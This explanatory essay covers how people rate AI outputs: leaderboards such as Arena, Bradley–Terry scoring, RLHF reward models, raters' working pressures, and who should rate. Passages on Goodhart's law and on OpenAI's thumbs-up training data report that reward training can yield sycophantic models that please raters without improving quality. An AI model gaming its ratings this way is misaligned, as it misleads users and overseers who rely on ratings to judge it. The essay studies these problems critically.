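# Human ratings as a measure of AI performance: who should rate and how ratings are gamed

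## What does it mean to judge an AI by human approval?

Human rating of AI means asking people to judge an AI system's output and using their judgments as data. Typically, a person types a question, such as how to word a difficult email to a colleague, sees two answers side by side and clicks on the one she prefers. A developer may then combine her choice with a few hundred thousand others to decide how the next version of the system will answer everyone else.

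A rater is someone whose judgment of an AI's output a company or researcher records and uses. Raters are also called annotators, labelers, evaluators or voters. The recorded judgment is a rating, and ratings have three main uses. Developers train models on them. Public leaderboards use them to rank competing models, and buyers consult the leaderboards. Companies that run chatbots also monitor users' thumbs up and thumbs down for signs that a new release has made the product worse, and adjust it accordingly. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) points out that people in all three cases attribute a fall in ratings to the system, when it could just as well reflect a change in the raters.

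### Why ask people at all?

Most readers can tell at a glance whether an email is tactful, but nobody has written a program that checks tact reliably, as programs can check sums and tests can check code. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the LMSYS post that launched what became the best-known public ranking, explains that the research group turned to human voters because people ask chatbots open-ended questions, and software that grades the answers is very hard to write. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) repeats a phrase from the earlier literature that describes such judgments as "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate."

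The idea of judging an AI by human approval is older than chatbots. OpenAI and DeepMind trained software agents to play Atari games by showing a person two short clips of play and asking which looked better. The agents had no access to the game's score, yet many played well, and some did better than agents trained on the score itself. Atari was a favorable test because the researchers could use the score to check afterwards whether human approval had taught the agents to play well, whereas a task like writing an email to a colleague has no score.

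The main alternative to human approval is a fixed test with an answer key. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in *Chatbot Arena* that test questions leak into training data over time, and that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard or even impossible to establish. Where a key exists, a fixed test is usually better. NVIDIA, which offers developers software for running such comparisons, advises them to use another method whenever they have known right answers and a metric that measures success.

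### The forms a rating takes

A rater can score an answer, say from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. She can also pick the better of two answers, which is called a pairwise comparison, or press thumbs up or thumbs down under a single answer. NVIDIA's tool is a hybrid in which the rater chooses among five grades, from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", and may also mark both outputs as bad or skip the pair.

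Scores look the most informative, but they are hard to pool because one person's 4 is another's 3. Chiang and colleagues asked voters to compare pairs of answers because they saw no practical way to hold tens of thousands of strangers to one grading standard, and picking the better of two answers doesn't require one. But that choice doesn't show whether either answer was any good, so many interfaces add a button for rejecting both. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down does record whether an answer was good, but only from users who bother to press it, and users who don't could be content or indifferent.

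People often give the higher score to the answer they choose. But psychologists have known since the 1970s that people sometimes choose A over B and then give B the higher score. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that ratings of AI may have the same problem, particularly on ambiguous or value-laden questions. If so, a company that switches from scoring answers to comparing them in pairs could get a different winner from the same people and answers.

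### From votes to a ranking

LMSYS launched the site now called Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena). Visitors type whatever they like, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. In the version that Chen and colleagues studied, visitors could then vote that A was better, B was better, the two were tied, or both were bad. They could also continue the conversation until they were able to decide. The site reveals the names only after the vote, and Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the ranking. Nobody trains the voters or gives them a list of criteria. Arena asks them, in *How It Works*, to decide which answer "best fits your needs". A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it gets a public rank, according to the site's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

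What comes in, then, is a long list of results of the form "A beat B". To turn the list into a ranking, Arena uses a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each model a single number, its strength s, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A)).

If the two strengths are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. As A's strength increases relative to the other model's, the exponential approaches 0 and the probability approaches 1. Only the difference between the strengths matters, so adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change any prediction. Fitting the formula means finding the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Some pairs of models meet far more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues give each vote on a frequently shown pair less weight to keep the site's choice of match-ups from skewing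 the result.

Suppose A wins 70 votes out of 100 against B. The odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1, and the gap in strength is the natural logarithm of that, 0.847. Arena publishes its numbers on a scale that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks models by the things they build, writes out the conversion: multiply the gap by 400 and divide by the natural logarithm of 10. For a gap of 0.847 this gives 147 points. (An Arena post on extensions of the method describes the step as multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000. Applied to natural logarithms, that recipe would give 339 points, so it leaves out the change to base 10.)

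The December 2023 update of LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* rated GPT-4-Turbo, then the leader, at 1217 and Llama-2-70B-chat at 1069. With a gap of 148 points, the leader would still be expected to lose about three in ten votes to a model well down the table, counting a tie as half a win for each. Claude-2.1 was six points above a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 51%, barely better than chance.

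The same update explains why Arena stopped using the chess federations' method, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game. That method gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for a chess player who may be improving. Bradley–Terry produces the same ratings whatever the order of the votes, which makes sense for a fixed version of a model because it does not improve between votes.

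Giving each model a single number is still a strong assumption. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C about 84% of the time. People's actual preferences may not fit this pattern. C might write better poetry than A and worse code, and then the result depends on what visitors happen to ask for that month. Chiang and colleagues concede that the formula may not fit exactly, and they compute their margins of error by a method that stays valid when it doesn't. But valid margins of error don't make one number an adequate description of a model that is good at some things and bad at others.

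The formula can also take extra terms, which Arena uses to remove influences on the vote that have nothing to do with the answer. In March 2026 the site began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias so that it would not count towards a model's estimated strength. It adjusts for the style of answers in a similar way. This is sensible, but it corrects only for biases that somebody thought to look for.

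### From ratings to training

Training applies the same formula to individual answers. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers adjust a model to produce outputs that human raters would probably prefer. Coyne describes four steps. Raters first compare or rank outputs by some criterion, such as which is less harmful. If several raters judged the same output, the developer combines their verdicts, perhaps by majority. The developer then fits a reward model to the results and uses it to train the language model.

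The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced, so that it takes in a question and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. Developers train it on pairs of answers that raters have already compared. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two rewards into a probability that the preferred answer wins, and training adjusts the reward model to raise that probability. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability, so a confident wrong prediction gets a much larger penalty than a hesitant one.

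Once trained, the reward model can score answers that no person has seen. Reinforcement learning relies on this because it needs scores for far more answers than raters could read. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards the kind of answer that scored well. This repeats many times. Reward models have recently been used in public rankings too. In July 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced an evaluation that ranks models using reward models built on millions of past votes, without new voters for each comparison.

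Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows as the language model's answers drift away from those it gave before this stage of training. Without the penalty, the model can end up giving only a handful of stock responses. The penalty also helps keep the model's answers similar to the ones raters judged, because the reward becomes a less reliable estimate of their approval as the answers become less similar.

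Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. This simplifies the process, but the training still depends on which responses raters picked.

A pairwise comparison also records only which answer the rater preferred, not whether either was good. A reward model fitted to these comparisons therefore has no natural zero. An answer with a reward of 3 ranks above one with a reward of 2, but the rater might have rejected both.

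### Approval, preference, correctness, benefit

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how long she has to sue her old landlord for her deposit, and the limit where she lives is three years. Answer A is well laid out and sympathetic about the landlord, but gives the limit as six years. Answer B gives the correct limit in one flat line. She would give either answer a thumbs up on its own, but when she sees them together she picks A, even though only B is correct. Neither answer helps her, because she plans to file next week anyway and neither mentions the free dispute service that would have got her deposit back without a court fee.

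The tenant approved of both answers and preferred A, but only B was correct, and neither benefited her. She can report only her approval and her preference. Somebody has to check the statute to find out which answer was correct, and ask her in a year how it went to find out whether either one benefited her.

Approval means that a rater judged an output favourably, whether or not it was good. Chen and colleagues use a simple model to distinguish approval from preference. A rater approves an answer if its quality, as she perceives it, reaches her threshold. She prefers whichever of two answers she perceives as better, so her threshold can change a lot without affecting her preference.

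Voters on Arena seem to have become harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better. Chen and colleagues analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share over the whole period was 17.1%. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024, with an increase in every pair. The stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

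The study identifies each "voter" by network address, which a household or an office may share. The data also don't include the text of the questions, so the study controls for harder questions using labels for language, topic and difficulty. Harder questions that those labels missed may explain some of the rise. Still, greater pickiness is the most natural explanation, because the pattern held when the same address judged the same pair, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023 had been.

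If so, a company that tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could see approval fall while its product stays the same, and might try to fix something that was not broken. A product can also improve a great deal while approval stays flat. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on Arena in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site barely moved, from 19.4% to 20.6%, so an approval rate alone would not have shown the improvement.

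People who collect ratings usually want to measure a target quality, such as correctness, harmlessness or benefit to the user, rather than approval or preference itself. Naming that quality is harder than it sounds. Developers often ask raters which answer is more helpful, but Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Even if all three are consistent and sincere, a developer who pools their answers has not measured any single quality.

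### When the measure becomes the target

Votes can be a useful measure even if they are imperfect. Tactful emails probably win more votes than rude ones, so counting votes is a reasonable way to get a rough idea of which chatbot writes better emails, but problems begin when people act on the count.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as the claim that a measure stops measuring well when it is used as a target. For example, suppose an answer's rating is the sum of its quality and its charm, which vary independently and to the same extent. If we take the highest-rated of a thousand answers, on average only half of its lead over an ordinary answer comes from quality, and the rest comes from charm. Choosing by rating still gives a better answer, on average, than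 choosing at random.

Gaming a rating means raising it without raising the quality it is supposed to measure. If charm is easier to add to an answer than quality, a process that rewards only the rating will favor charm. Ratings then go up while quality stays the same, and a high rating becomes weaker evidence of quality than it was before anyone tried to raise it. This does not require bad intentions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this pressure automatically, thousands of times over, and may produce a model that is good at pleasing raters even though no one wanted that. A company that profits from a high ranking, or an outsider with a grudge, may also game ratings deliberately by rigging the votes.

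A rating is always a particular person's verdict, which raises two questions. The first is whose approval should count, and why they should decide rather than others. The second is how a system, or the people behind it, can get approval that the output has not earned.

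## Who rates AI systems now, and under what pressures?

Roughly five groups of people rate AI systems today: contractors whom outsourcing firms employ by the thousand, specialists such as lawyers and programmers who sign up through talent brokers, crowdworkers whom researchers pay a small sum per task, ordinary users who press thumbs up or thumbs down, and visitors to Arena who cast votes. The first three groups rate for money, and someone who needs the next task may choose a rating for reasons unrelated to the answer.

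### How people become raters

Google relies on contractors for many of the people who rate its Gemini models. One is GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, which employs some raters directly and gets others from staffing agencies. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes how a recruiter looking for teachers contacted Ricardo Levario on LinkedIn just after he had left a career in elementary schools. He became one of GlobalLogic's first 25 "super raters", who usually have a master's degree or a doctorate and earn $20 an hour or more. Generalist raters start at $16 an hour for the same kind of work. GlobalLogic had about 1,400 raters on the contract in spring 2025, down from 1,800 that January. Google doesn't publish a total, but a union organizer estimates it at up to 12,000 people across seven to ten firms.

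Specialists more often come through brokers, and Mercor is among the largest. It began by matching software engineers in India with American companies, and Gazetteer SF reports that it now contracts biologists, engineers and mathematics PhDs to label data for OpenAI, Google and others. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, applicants to such platforms sit a video interview with an AI avatar, which assesses their pauses and speaking pace as well as their knowledge. Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants. The low rate shows that many people want the work, but not that the interview selects good raters, since a chemist who speaks haltingly may be excellent at judging answers.

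Other platforms recruit on a large scale. The Pulitzer Center (2025) counted more than 5,770 job advertisements from one of them, Mindrift, in about four months of 2025. Mindrift calls the positions "gigs", and many of its workers say they waited weeks or months for a first task.

Crowdworkers sign up to sites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where anyone can post small paid tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers this way, and 58 of them had used crowdworkers to evaluate the output of AI models. The researcher who posts the task usually screens the workers, often with a short qualification task, but passing one is only a weak guarantee of accurate work. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compared people and AI models at marking particular passages in texts, and found that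 crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task made about as many errors as the models.

Nobody recruits or screens ordinary users, yet their ratings can also be used in training. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that in 2025 it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to the rewards it trained on. OpenAI said the change weakened another signal that had been limiting sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

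Arena's voters are also self-selected. They are unpaid and unsupervised, so they have no reason to rush or to please anyone, but they also have no reason to look anything up. One advantage they have over nearly all paid raters is that they judge answers to their own questions and know what they meant to ask.

### Two rater pools from 2022

OpenAI and Anthropic each trained an assistant on human ratings in 2022, and they chose their raters in nearly opposite ways.

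To choose raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers compared applicants' judgments with their own and screened out people who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They called the rejection "soft", which suggests some discretion near the cutoff. They also graded applicants' replies to sensitive prompts. Raters who got the job could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. Coyne quotes the researchers' description of the result: "we are aligning to our preferences".

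Anthropic selected crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them on agreement. It mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and banned only a small number whose work was very poor. Its researchers hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more thoroughly checked set of ratings. But they also kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, and Coyne points out that this mixed the researchers' judgments into the raters'.

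An applicant might think a chatbot should answer questions about medication doses when the researchers would rather it declined. If such questions make up a third of the test and she agrees with the researchers on everything else, she scores 67%. OpenAI's rule would count against her however good her reasons were. Anthropic would have kept her, but it would also have kept some people who disagreed with everyone because they weren't reading the answers.

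Whether a company is justified in screening raters for agreement with its researchers depends on what it wants the raters for. Either way, the raters' later agreement with one another is partly a result of the selection, so it is weaker evidence that each of them independently spotted the better answer.

### Project Lily

The most detailed account of current practice comes from two reports in the technology publication 404 Media in September 2026. The first, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), draws on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels, real prompts and the rating system itself. Cox reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors on the project reading real ChatGPT conversations.

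A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, which may include the whole conversation. She then summarizes what she believes the user was asking for, and rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. According to one guide, answers should show an understanding of the user's intent, give accurate help and be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to avoid presenting itself as human.

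Writing the summary first is sensible because a rater who has misread the question may approve a good answer to a different one. But she can't ask the user whether she has understood. A box above the prompt sometimes outlines how the user has used ChatGPT before, which helps, though not always enough. A contractor reading the conversation about the tenant's lost deposit would not know that the tenant planned to file her claim next week unless the tenant had typed it.

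Privacy protections can make rating harder. The dashboard leaves out usernames, and OpenAI told 404 Media that it filters personal information out of conversations before contractors see them. The company's description of the filter warns that it can remove too little or too much. Contractors may therefore read something private, or have to judge an answer to a question with pieces missing.

The instruction to mark down sycophancy requires contractors to lower their ratings of some answers that the user would have loved. This may well be good for users, and it counteracts the influence of the thumbs-up button. But the ratings then reflect OpenAI's view of how warm a chatbot should be, as contractors understand it from a guide, rather than what users like. In that respect, Project Lily looks more like InstructGPT than like Anthropic's 2022 experiment. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that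 it also uses human review to improve its models.

The second report, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), also covers OpenAI's other projects. An internal document indicates that these projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Some contractors review the others' work. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor.

### What the pressures do to a rating

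Raters' oldest complaint is about time limits. In 2023, Bloomberg spoke to six contract workers who checked answers from Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. Internal documents set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer, according to Bloomberg's report as quoted by OSNews. The workers said the subjects ranged from medication doses to state laws. Pay was as low as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

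Data workers still complain that they have too little time for their tasks. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. Many had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those workers felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

In three minutes, a rater can see that an answer is well organized and polite, but she may not have time to find the statute that shows it is wrong. She will therefore tend to reward what she can see at a glance, and a sympathetic answer that gives the tenant the wrong deadline will beat a flat one that gives the right deadline.

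Paying by the task adds to the pressure. A communications expert identified as Victoria, who had rated for a leading AI lab through a broker, told Bianet that the client sharply cut the time allowed per task and that workers got no pay for tasks that ran over. If, for example, a task pays $10 only if she submits it within twenty minutes, and she notices an unchecked citation at minute nineteen, she will lose the $10 by checking it but keep it by guessing, unless someone finds out.

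Unpaid waiting has a similar effect. Two thirds of the workers in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. Victoria said that the workforce on her project tripled, new tasks disappeared within seconds, and her hours fell from twenty a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. Someone in that position will probably take whatever task appears, even if she suspects another rater would do it better.

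The fear of losing the work is harder to link to particular ratings. Victoria's colleagues worried openly that a single poorly rated task might get them removed, and she said team leaders rarely answered questions about changing guidelines. Fraizer reports that content moderators at GlobalLogic had to maintain 97% accuracy while managers forbade them from asking each other too many questions. If accuracy there means agreement with a reviewer or an answer key, as it usually does, a moderator can disagree at most three times in a hundred. When she is unsure, it is safest for her to guess what the reviewer would say, so her rating is no longer an independent opinion.

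The firings at GlobalLogic that Fraizer describes followed disputes over pay and organizing, not over ratings. Levario had helped circulate a survey of working conditions, and the company then banned the use of its social channels during working hours. He filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi and lost his job within hours of receiving a reply. Fortune (2025) describes a recording, supplied by the union, of a manager discouraging staff from discussing money and days off with everyone. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer. Google replied that Hitachi employed the workers and was responsible for their conditions. Workers who have watched colleagues lose their jobs for speaking up may still be slow to report that a guideline is wrong.

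Some raters are told to judge answers on subjects they don't know. GlobalLogic's raters used to be able to skip a prompt if they lacked the necessary expertise, for instance in coding or mathematics. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on internal guidance that told them to stop doing this. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, they were instead to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note saying what knowledge they lacked. They could still skip prompts that were missing a lot of information or that contained harmful content requiring a special consent form. One contractor objected, having thought the point of skipping was to pass the task to somebody better.

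Google told Engadget that raters assess style, format and other things besides content. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to judge only the parts they understood.

This reply is partly right, because a rater who knows no chemistry can still tell that a table is unreadable. But if her score for the layout is averaged with a chemist's score for the chemistry, good formatting raises the score of a wrong answer. Collecting more ratings won't help, because raters who can't judge the chemistry will all tend to rely on the layout, so their mistakes will tend to lean the same way instead of cancelling out in the average.

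In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of workers said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The organizers tested the questionnaire on union members and shared it through social media and workers' networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to fill it in. Bianet's interviewees are pseudonymous, and their experiences varied. A man it calls Deniz had two fairly good years rating for Yandex, the Russian search company, until the project ended without notice. Bianet describes Yandex as paying less than Mercor but offering more stability and stronger human team leaders.

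Still, workers at several companies have described much the same pressures since 2023, and internal documents back up their accounts of the three-minute deadlines and the rule against skipping. It seems unlikely that they are all exaggerating. But there is no measurement of how many ratings go wrong as a result. A company could find out fairly cheaply by giving a random half of its raters twice as long and checking both halves' ratings against verified answers.

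### Raters who use AI, and one who picked the worst answers

A rater under pressure can take a shortcut by asking a chatbot, but the documents that Cox obtained forbid it. The ban also covers reviewers, who may not use even Grammarly or AI translation when they write feedback. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

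The evidence that people break the rule comes mainly from the workers. One contractor told Cox about seeing people use AI "all the time", and said people lost their jobs for it all the time too. Another admitted doing it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. These accounts come from a few anonymous people and don't show how common the practice is.

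Nobody seems to have published a measured rate for people who rate answers for AI companies. The nearest figures concern crowdworkers who write text. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of the 100 researchers with experience of such studies had noticed AI-written responses in their data. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which may mean that newer researchers had missed some. The same paper cites an estimate from 2023 that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used AI to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using it for open-ended questions. (Nine of the people who answered the researchers' own survey admitted to using AI for parts of it.)

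Those numbers may be too high for ratings, since clicking on an answer takes less effort than writing a paragraph. They could also be too low, because the hard part of rating is reading two long answers closely, and a chatbot can do all of that. There is currently no good way to tell which guess is right.

Raters who use AI are difficult to catch. Reviewers have written instructions not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because the tools are "not reliable". Velutharambath and colleagues review studies in which detectors did much worse on paraphrased text and unfamiliar subjects, and text written jointly by a person and an AI is even harder to detect. If a rater only clicks on an answer, there is no prose to examine. Reviewers therefore check the written critiques for repeated words and AI-style punctuation, and watch for work that arrives very quickly.

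Each of those signs also fits some honest people. A contractor who works fast because of time limits may look like one who is cheating. Under the document's rules, reviewers should judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, which should help. They also should not explain why they suspect AI, since that would make its use easier to hide. This secrecy makes sense for catching cheaters, but it leaves a wrongly accused rater with nothing specific to answer.

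Companies have good reason to care about AI assistance, because it changes the ratings. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers made over 7,000 judgments on subjective questions, some with suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and their labels moved strongly towards the ones the AI had proposed.

The researchers then used the AI-assisted labels as an answer key for testing AI models. On some labels, the same models' F1 scores were as much as 0.56 higher than with a key made by people working alone. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for finding the items it should find without flagging others. A contractor who asks ChatGPT which of two ChatGPT answers is better would introduce the same circularity, because OpenAI would receive its own model's opinion instead of a person's.

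Some raters may deliberately sabotage models rather than just take shortcuts. Another contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, claimed in an interview with Cox to have sabotaged them by either choosing outputs at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too.

The contractor is probably right about the difference, at least on a large project. If honest raters prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, A's share falls to 69% when 5% of raters choose at random, and to 68% when that 5% reverse their honest choices. A saboteur can do more damage on a small project, where one rater among ten specialists provides a tenth of the data and may be the only person to see a given pair. This is one anonymous claim, and the stated aim was to make models worse in general. A rater who misreports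 to push the result in a chosen direction can be harder to outvote.

### Checks that reward agreement

To catch careless or dishonest raters, companies usually plant questions whose answers they already know, pay second reviewers, and calculate how often raters agree with one another.

Planted questions work very well against random clicking. Suppose a company hides 20 of them, each with two options, among a rater's ordinary tasks and requires at least 15 correct answers. Someone who clicks at random will pass about 2% of the time, while a careful rater who gets 90% of such questions right will pass about 99% of the time. The contractor who claims to pick the worst answers would fail almost at once, unless they could recognize the planted questions.

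The answer key used to test raters can be simply correct about whether code runs, but on whether a reply is "appropriately warm" it reflects its author's opinion. Coyne argues that testing raters against the designers' answers suits a project that aims to extend the designers' own judgments to new cases. It makes little sense for learning what the public wants, because a rater can then fail by reporting her view honestly. Companies also have a reason to plant easy questions, since it would be unfair to fire people over debatable ones. A rater can pass them all and still be poor at the difficult cases that the company needs people for.

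Second reviewers can in principle handle difficult cases, but a reviewer may be another contractor with the same guide. Suppose a rater spends ten minutes discovering that a fluent answer cites a law that no longer exists. She then has to convince a reviewer who hasn't looked it up, while a rater who approved the answer would have nothing to explain. If the reviewer's verdict affects whether she gets more work, she will soon learn to skip corrections that are hard to defend. A reviewer who checked the law would reward the better rater, but someone would have to pay for the extra time.

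Agreement scores have the same weakness. Suppose raters compare a hundred pairs of answers, and the better-written answer is correct in seventy pairs and wrong in the other thirty. All but one of the raters are in a hurry and always pick the better-written answer, so they agree with each other on every pair but are right on only seventy. The remaining rater looks everything up and is right every time, so she agrees with the others on only seventy pairs. A rule that removed anyone below 75% agreement would remove the most accurate rater.

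The usual correction for chance makes her look even worse beside her colleagues, because it counts agreement beyond chance as good. It subtracts the agreement two people would reach by chance, then divides by the largest possible gain over chance. With two options that come up equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so her score is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.4, while her colleagues score 1.

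Unclear instructions can also lower agreement between raters. InstructGPT's raters were instructed to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne suggests that a rater given such an instruction may not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or her own opinion, and that this confusion may partly explain why raters so often disagree. If so, removing the raters who disagree most would hide the fact that the instructions were badly written.

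Planted questions are the easiest of these checks to repair. A company could choose pairs in which the more attractive answer is provably wrong, as in the tenant's case. The check would then pass the rater who looks things up and fail her hurried colleagues. But someone would first have to read the statute, which takes more work than asking the researchers for their opinion. The repair also wouldn't work for questions of taste, such as how warm an email should be, because there is no statute to consult.

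## What entitles someone to rate?

A lawyer who has read the statute has an obvious claim to rate a chatbot's answer about the deadline for suing a landlord. Her claim to rate its tone is much weaker, because legal training doesn't teach how warm a chatbot should be. The tenant who asked the question and the company that built the chatbot may each feel that the tone is theirs to decide.

People could claim a right to rate on at least five grounds. The company has a mandate to decide because it built the product and has to answer for it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, includes protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its aims. The lawyer knows the law. The tenant is the user the answer is meant to help, and only she knows what she was trying to find out. Her old landlord may never open the chatbot, but the answer affects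 him too because he will face the lawsuit. A random group of citizens could claim to represent the public, which has an interest in how a system that millions of people consult handles disputes like this one.

*Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) uses a scheme from organizational theory that matches institutions with the ways they justify their decisions. A state relies on democratic participation, a profession on expertise and a corporation on its market position. The scheme describes how institutions usually justify their decisions but doesn't assess whether those justifications are good. For example, a large market share may explain why a company gets to decide what millions of people read without showing that it should.

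### Coyne's three roles

Coyne, of the University of Toronto, argues that developers should decide what they want from raters before designing anything else. He distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Extension means applying the designers' own judgment to cases they have no time to look at. A designer who wants short, plain answers can't read a million of them, so she hires people to pick the ones she would have picked. If she disagrees with a rater's choice, she has no reason to defer to it. She should hire people who tend to agree with her, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and drop those who disagree too often. She should ask them something like "Which best fits company policy?" She can check the raters against one another or against her own answer key. She can also reduce their votes to a single yes or no, because disagreement among raters in this role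 is mostly noise.

Raters in the evidence role give designers reason to believe something, such as that an answer is false. For factual questions, designers should choose raters for their expertise and ask them what they think is true. Agreement between raters is then a reasonable check, and a majority verdict is usually enough, because people judging the same fact should reach the same answer. But like the hurried raters discussed earlier, they may all favor an answer because it is well written.

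Ratings can also be evidence of what a community believes or values. The developer then needs either a representative sample or people who are unusually good at judging what others think, and can ask them whether most people would find an answer offensive. It makes no sense to check whether the raters agree, because a divided community should produce divided ratings, or to check them against an answer key written by the designers. The developer should also keep the percentages, because if 55% of people find a joke offensive, labeling it only "offensive" loses most of what the survey found.

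Raters with authority don't have to convince anyone. Their decision gives the designers a reason to act simply because of who the raters are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". One person with a rating job doesn't have this authority, but Coyne thinks a group could acquire it if it were a random or representative sample of the population and the company had agreed to be bound by its decision. The instructions should make the consequences of rating clear, for instance by asking whether the system should be able to produce an output at all. The company should not remove raters for disagreeing with one another or with an answer key.

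How to combine raters' votes is a moral question as well as a statistical one. Majority rule is the default, and people who lose one vote can often accept it if they have a fair chance of winning the next. A minority that loses every time has no such chance, so a developer may need to give that minority's votes extra weight.

Coyne argues that a panel could have authority over the company that recruits, instructs and pays it, just as governments create independent agencies and then let those agencies supervise them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a company can dismiss its panel at will, while a government usually has to change the law to abolish an agency.

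### Why the roles don't mix easily

A company can't coherently ask the same people to apply its judgment on its behalf and to exercise authority over that judgment, because the first role removes the independence that the second requires. Suppose it picks a thousand people at random to decide when a chatbot should refuse political requests. It trains them on examples with approved answers, drops the two hundred who disagree with its researchers, and reverses any decisions it dislikes. The remaining eight hundred are no longer a random sample and no longer have an independent say.

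Extension usually clashes with evidence too, because a rater who thinks the designers are wrong has to choose between giving their opinion and giving what she believes is true. The two don't clash if the designers only want to get the facts right, but then they should simply hire people who know the facts. Evidence and authority combine more easily. Coyne borrows the example of a jury from the philosopher David Estlund. We have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because it tends to find the truth and because the court chose its members at random.

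Coyne describes three ways in which companies get this wrong, including self-defeat and fragmentation. Self-defeat happens when parts of a rating process work against each other. Anthropic's 2022 Slack channel is a mild case, because it diluted the crowdworkers' independent judgment. Fragmentation results from vague instructions like InstructGPT's, which leave each rater to guess what role to take, and nobody can separate the guesses afterwards.

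Misattribution happens when a company's public account of its raters doesn't match how it uses them. It may describe them as experts or representatives of the public while its own staff keep control of the result. Coyne considers this especially troubling because the company can then appear to share responsibility for harm when that responsibility is really its own.

### Tone, politics, offense and medicine

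Most answers raise several questions at once, so Coyne recommends splitting the rating into parts and choosing a role for each. He works through several cases.

Tone is the easiest case because there is no correct answer to whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and outsiders have little standing to complain about either. Coyne therefore recommends extension, perhaps with some evidence about what customers like.

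Coyne argues that judging a medication dose requires factual evidence, because the designers know no more about doses than the raters do. But most raters lack this expertise too, so a developer who takes the argument seriously needs pharmacists, who should rate the dose separately from the layout.

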